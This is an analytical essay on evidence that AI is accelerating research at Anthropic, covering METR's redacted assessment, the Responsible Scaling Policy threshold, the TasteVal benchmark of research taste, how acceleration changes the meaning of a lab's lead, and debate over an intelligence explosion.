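The estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public models' scores, but that the internal scores rule this out. However, dprkay (2026), a forum user who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also matched the data well. A one-off jump could therefore explain part of what looks like a doubling.

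METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Both explanations could be partly right, since METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A new training method could have started the faster pace, and AI could have sustained it.

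Even at this pace, AI was not doing Anthropic's research by itself. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts.

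Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and it suggests that Anthropic expects rivals to copy what they can learn about its methods.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

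Other parts of the process also limited METR's independence. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

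### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for acceleration in AI progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of that pace, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

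Over about three months, Anthropic's public statements moved closer to saying that it had met the threshold of a twofold speedup in its research from AI. In an August report, it wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of that report that the total exceeded 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

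Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

METR's numbers are close enough to the threshold that its exact wording matters. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. With METR's AECI estimate of 1.9, the same share gives 1.7 times. The September system card describes the test as requiring AI alone to double the pace, and neither figure meets that requirement. Cotra's reading requires only that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's main conclusion meets that standard, as long as no sustained stretch before October 2025 was much faster than the average for the period.

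Outside reviews found weaknesses in Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

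### Comparing Anthropic with other labs

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't measure a lead over other labs. Suppose AI has raised lab A's gains from 12 to 24 points a year, and lab B's from 18 to 27. AI has helped A more, but B is still progressing faster. Calculating a lead would require using the same method to estimate both labs' current progress and AI's share in it.

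In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its AI had reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. OpenAI expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than such activity figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

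OpenAI's second account, published in November, includes an "OpenAI ECI". Such an index could eventually be compared with Anthropic's AECI, but only if both used the same benchmarks, scale and baseline period. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also took part in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but it tested how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents.

None of this provides a figure for OpenAI comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic. A comparison with Google DeepMind would also need internal data from the lab. Public scores can show that a lab's models are improving quickly, but not how much of that improvement AI caused.

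### TasteVal

Another approach is to give models from different labs the same research problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure part of research taste, which it defines as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It supplies the problem and measures the other two skills.

Its eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words. A separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, so the tested model's programming ability doesn't affect its score. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

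Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia, and they used the same coding model under the same limits.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a result and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

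The best models' multipliers have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, so the ratio between two models' multipliers can be converted into months, as with time horizons. On the seven tasks that both models attempted, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had multipliers of 2.25 and 1.68, which puts Opus 5.5 ahead by 1.3 months. Fable 5.1's interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, equivalent to seven months of progress, although the errors are strongly correlated between models.

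TasteVal shows much slower progress when it measures the quality of the final result instead of the computation saved. Quality scores double only every 14.6 months and show no clear acceleration. A likely reason is that results improve more and more slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much earlier. A model that scores twice as high as another therefore counts as more than a year ahead, while one that needs half the computation counts as three months ahead.

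The results also give a rough estimate of how much an ordinary lead helps with research. The compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the ECI, so a model 5 points ahead should get about 2.1 times as much out of its experiments. Uncertainty in that rate gives a range of 1.5 to 3.1 times. If the same held for research at a frontier lab, a rival with about twice as much computing power for experiments could cancel the advantage.

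It may not hold, because TasteVal's tasks are small and give quick, clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The human baseline came from experts who had seen the scoring method, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

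Unlike the best experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained an invention new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive on these tasks.

### Choosing what to study

Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that test this judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

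Two other tests had similar results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated research proposals with papers people published in the same four fields. The models were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers went on to try.

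All of these tests score models against human opinions or choices, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The tests are still good evidence that models can't yet replace the people who direct a lab's research. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. A lab with slightly weaker models could therefore stay ahead if its researchers choose better problems.

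### How acceleration changes the unit

Faster progress can make a constant capability gap look like a shrinking lead when the lead is measured in months. If one lab stays 5 ECI points ahead while the frontier's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, its lead appears to fall from four months to two.

The next table applies METR's different estimates of Anthropic's acceleration to an earlier pace of 15 points a year.

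| Estimate | Acceleration | Points a year | Value of a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 15 | 4.0 months |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 16.5 | 3.6 months |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 21 | 2.9 months |
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 28.5 | 2.1 months |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 43.5 | 1.4 months |

Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, or four months of progress at the old pace. Fable 5.2 came out only 68 days after Astra, so the highest public score rose at a rate of 27 points a year between the two releases. At that rate, the lead was a little over two months. A single jump is weak evidence of a new trend, but using the old pace may now overstate leads by a factor of almost 2.

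Converting a lead from points to months becomes ambiguous if only one lab has accelerated. Suppose A leads B by 5 points and gains 30 points a year, while B gains 15. A was at B's current level two months ago, but B will need four months to reach A's current level. By then A will be 10 points ahead. The two-month figure describes how recently A passed B's current level, while the four-month figure is more useful for predicting when B will have today's best capabilities.

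If a lab's research speed doubles, its lead can shrink from four months to two and still represent the same amount of AI research. But defenders who have to install software fixes or train staff may not have sped up at all, so they would have two fewer months to do that work.

### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

METR's report led some researchers to expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) much sooner. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people could draw from it. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they had thought. The other is that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

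Davidson considers the report strong evidence for the first conclusion, because AI is already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. It is only moderate evidence for the second, which depends on a feedback loop. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to make AI more capable.

The report is most informative about the first step, since a moderate rise in capability was followed by a large rise in useful labour. It is less informative about the second step, where progress roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. This counts against the view that a chip shortage would prevent any large speedup, but the shortage could still limit progress later, especially if some new methods work only in very large training runs. On the third step, Davidson finds slightly more progress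 for a given effort than expected.

Whether progress keeps accelerating affects how much a small lead matters. Suppose two labs follow the same path two months apart. If the pace settles at 30 points a year, the leader stays 5 points ahead. If the pace keeps rising and reaches 120 points a year, the lead grows to 20 points. Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could cope with that.

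Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models of this feedback loop, as illustrations rather than forecasts. In one, from the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone kept progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. In the other, an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, the outcome depends heavily on how much work people still do. If AI runs all the research, progress sustains itself across most of the range the economists consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

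Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by METR's results on judgment.

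If they are right, a lead of a few months will matter little in fields such as medicine or law, where organisations may need years to change how they work. It could matter more in AI labs, which adopt their own models first, and in cyberattacks, because criminals can use a new model the day it comes out and companies may need months to repair their systems.
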